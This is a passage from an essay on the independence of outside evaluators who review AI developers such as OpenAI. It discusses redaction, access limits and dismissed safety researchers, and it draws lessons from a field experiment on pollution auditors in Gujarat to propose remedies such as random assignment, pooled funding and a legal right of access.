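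Critics compared the agreements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz objected that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. None appears to cover its withholding decisions either. Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements as useful work that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow. OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

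OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. Mowshowitz writes that the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. The researchers argue that the structure of the new agreements makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants, and they see a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made that commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

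Outsiders can't tell whether the three dismissed employees broke a reasonable rule, and Mowshowitz leaves that question open. Companies are entitled to enforce confidentiality, and an employee who tells an evaluator too much may expose real secrets. But Mowshowitz points out that even a justified dismissal can make other employees cautious about talking to evaluators. This matters for withholding decisions because reviewers often need employees to tell them about unmarked omissions, and the approved list lets the company find out who is talking.

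Some evidence suggests that invited evaluators can publish unwelcome findings about AI even though they depend on its developers for access. NPR mentions a recent outside report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. The report alarmed people in the field and led some to call for new regulation. It is less certain that evaluators can be as frank about a particular company's conduct.

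### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on reviewers who depend on the firms they review comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to undergo regular pollution audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers changed the arrangement:

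- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how accurate their reports were.

The remaining plants kept the old system, under which auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while the back-checks put the figure at about 59%. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected regulators to act on accurate reports.

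The researchers changed several things together, so the main result can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that AI evaluators mislead anyone. Commercial auditors in Gujarat competed for fees in a market where false reports were routine, whereas non-profits like METR take no fee and publish their limitations. Two lessons still apply to AI evaluators. An auditor's honesty can depend heavily on who appoints them, and fairly simple rules can improve it.

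Paying evaluators from a central pool would be easy to copy and would help with commercial firms such as Faculty, but it would do little for METR, whose difficulty is access. Random assignment would help more. Suppose, for example, that five accredited organisations are qualified to review a developer and a draw decides which one does so each year. Each has a 20% chance of the next assignment, including one whose last report annoyed the company. If the company can reject one organisation without giving a reason, that evaluator's chance drops to zero and the others' rise to 25%, so even one free veto restores the pressure to avoid annoying the company. A developer should still be able to object to an evaluator, for example over a failed background check, but someone else should rule on the objection.

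Random assignment would also lose some of the knowledge that reviewers gain by working with the same company repeatedly. METR's earlier work at Anthropic presumably helps it ask better questions there, and a newcomer would spend part of each engagement learning how the company works. Longer assignments, perhaps three years, would let reviewers build up some of that knowledge without giving the company a say over who comes next.

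Back-checks are harder to apply to redactions than to plant emissions because a second technician can measure the emissions again, while reviewers can honestly disagree about whether a redaction is justified. But a second reviewer could check the more factual parts of a verdict, such as whether the developer marked every deletion or whether a supposed secret was already public. California's five-year retention rule would keep the original text available for this. Paying reviewers for accuracy would be reasonable for those factual parts but risky for the rest, since it would reward them for guessing what the second reviewer would think.

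### Ways to make reviewers less dependent

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Terms agreed and published before work starts | bargaining over the text once the results are known | offer poor terms, or none |
| Redaction only for listed reasons | deletion of unwelcome findings | interpret "confidential" broadly |
| Mandatory materiality statement | silent removal of important evidence | keep evidence outside the agreed scope |
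| Pooled funding | fear of losing a fee | refuse access |
| Legal right of access | fear of not being invited back | cooperate as little as the law allows |

Agreeing terms beforehand is the easiest remedy, but its value depends on the terms. Those for the Frontier Risk Report let companies withdraw silently. It would be better to announce each engagement when it begins, so that readers notice if no report appears. Some companies might then decline to take part, which is presumably why METR allowed silent withdrawal. That concession was defensible for a first pilot, but it becomes less so as assessments become routine.

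Apollo's clause is a good model for narrow redaction rights, because it rules out deleting a finding merely for being unfavourable. Its weakness is the word "confidential". Reuters quotes a person familiar with past dealings who said that crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. A company could therefore delete an embarrassing fact and sincerely call it confidential. An outsider needs to settle such disagreements. OpenAI's November protocols include dispute resolution, but if that procedure is internal, the company would still be judging its own case.

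METR already includes materiality statements as its normal practice, and a legislator or a standards body could easily make them compulsory. Evaluators then wouldn't have to bargain for them, and under such a rule OpenAI could not have prevented one in the pilot review. The statements should also cover questions the developer refused to put in scope, since the most important limits on the Hugging Face report were of that kind. But a materiality statement from a dependent reviewer is only as reliable as the reviewer. METR says its judgement of what was relevant enough to mention is subjective, and it let companies remove some interesting supporting details without a note.

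Pooled funding would be affordable. At Brundage and colleagues' rough figure of $1 million for a second-level audit, reviewing five developers each year would cost about $5 million. The pool would have to cover computing as well as salaries, because the Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 of model time in six days. If a developer supplies the computing for free, the evaluators still depend on that developer, and probably on its own model to read the transcripts. With their own budget, they could run part of the analysis on another company's model, though the developer would have to let the transcripts leave its systems or give the other model access to them.

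Only a legal right of access removes the fear that Wijk and colleagues described, since a developer can't be discouraged from doing something the law requires. An airline, for example, can't turn away crash investigators because it disliked their last report. The law would also have to stop the developer from choosing its reviewer, which Illinois's audit requirement does not do. Otherwise the developer could still reject any particular reviewer, as long as it admitted someone.

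Legally compelling access could make companies less helpful. OpenAI's researchers explained their data to the investigators at short notice, and the company supplied a much larger dataset than it had first planned. Staff answering a legal demand may hand over only what it specifies. METR made a related point in June, when it welcomed the chance to develop evaluation methods without the friction of formal oversight. It would probably be best to have both compulsory and voluntary access. An assigned reviewer with legal access would check each developer's redactions and omissions every year, while invited evaluators continued to try out deeper methods on whatever terms they could get. Readers could then compare what a company shows invited evaluators with what the assigned reviewer finds.
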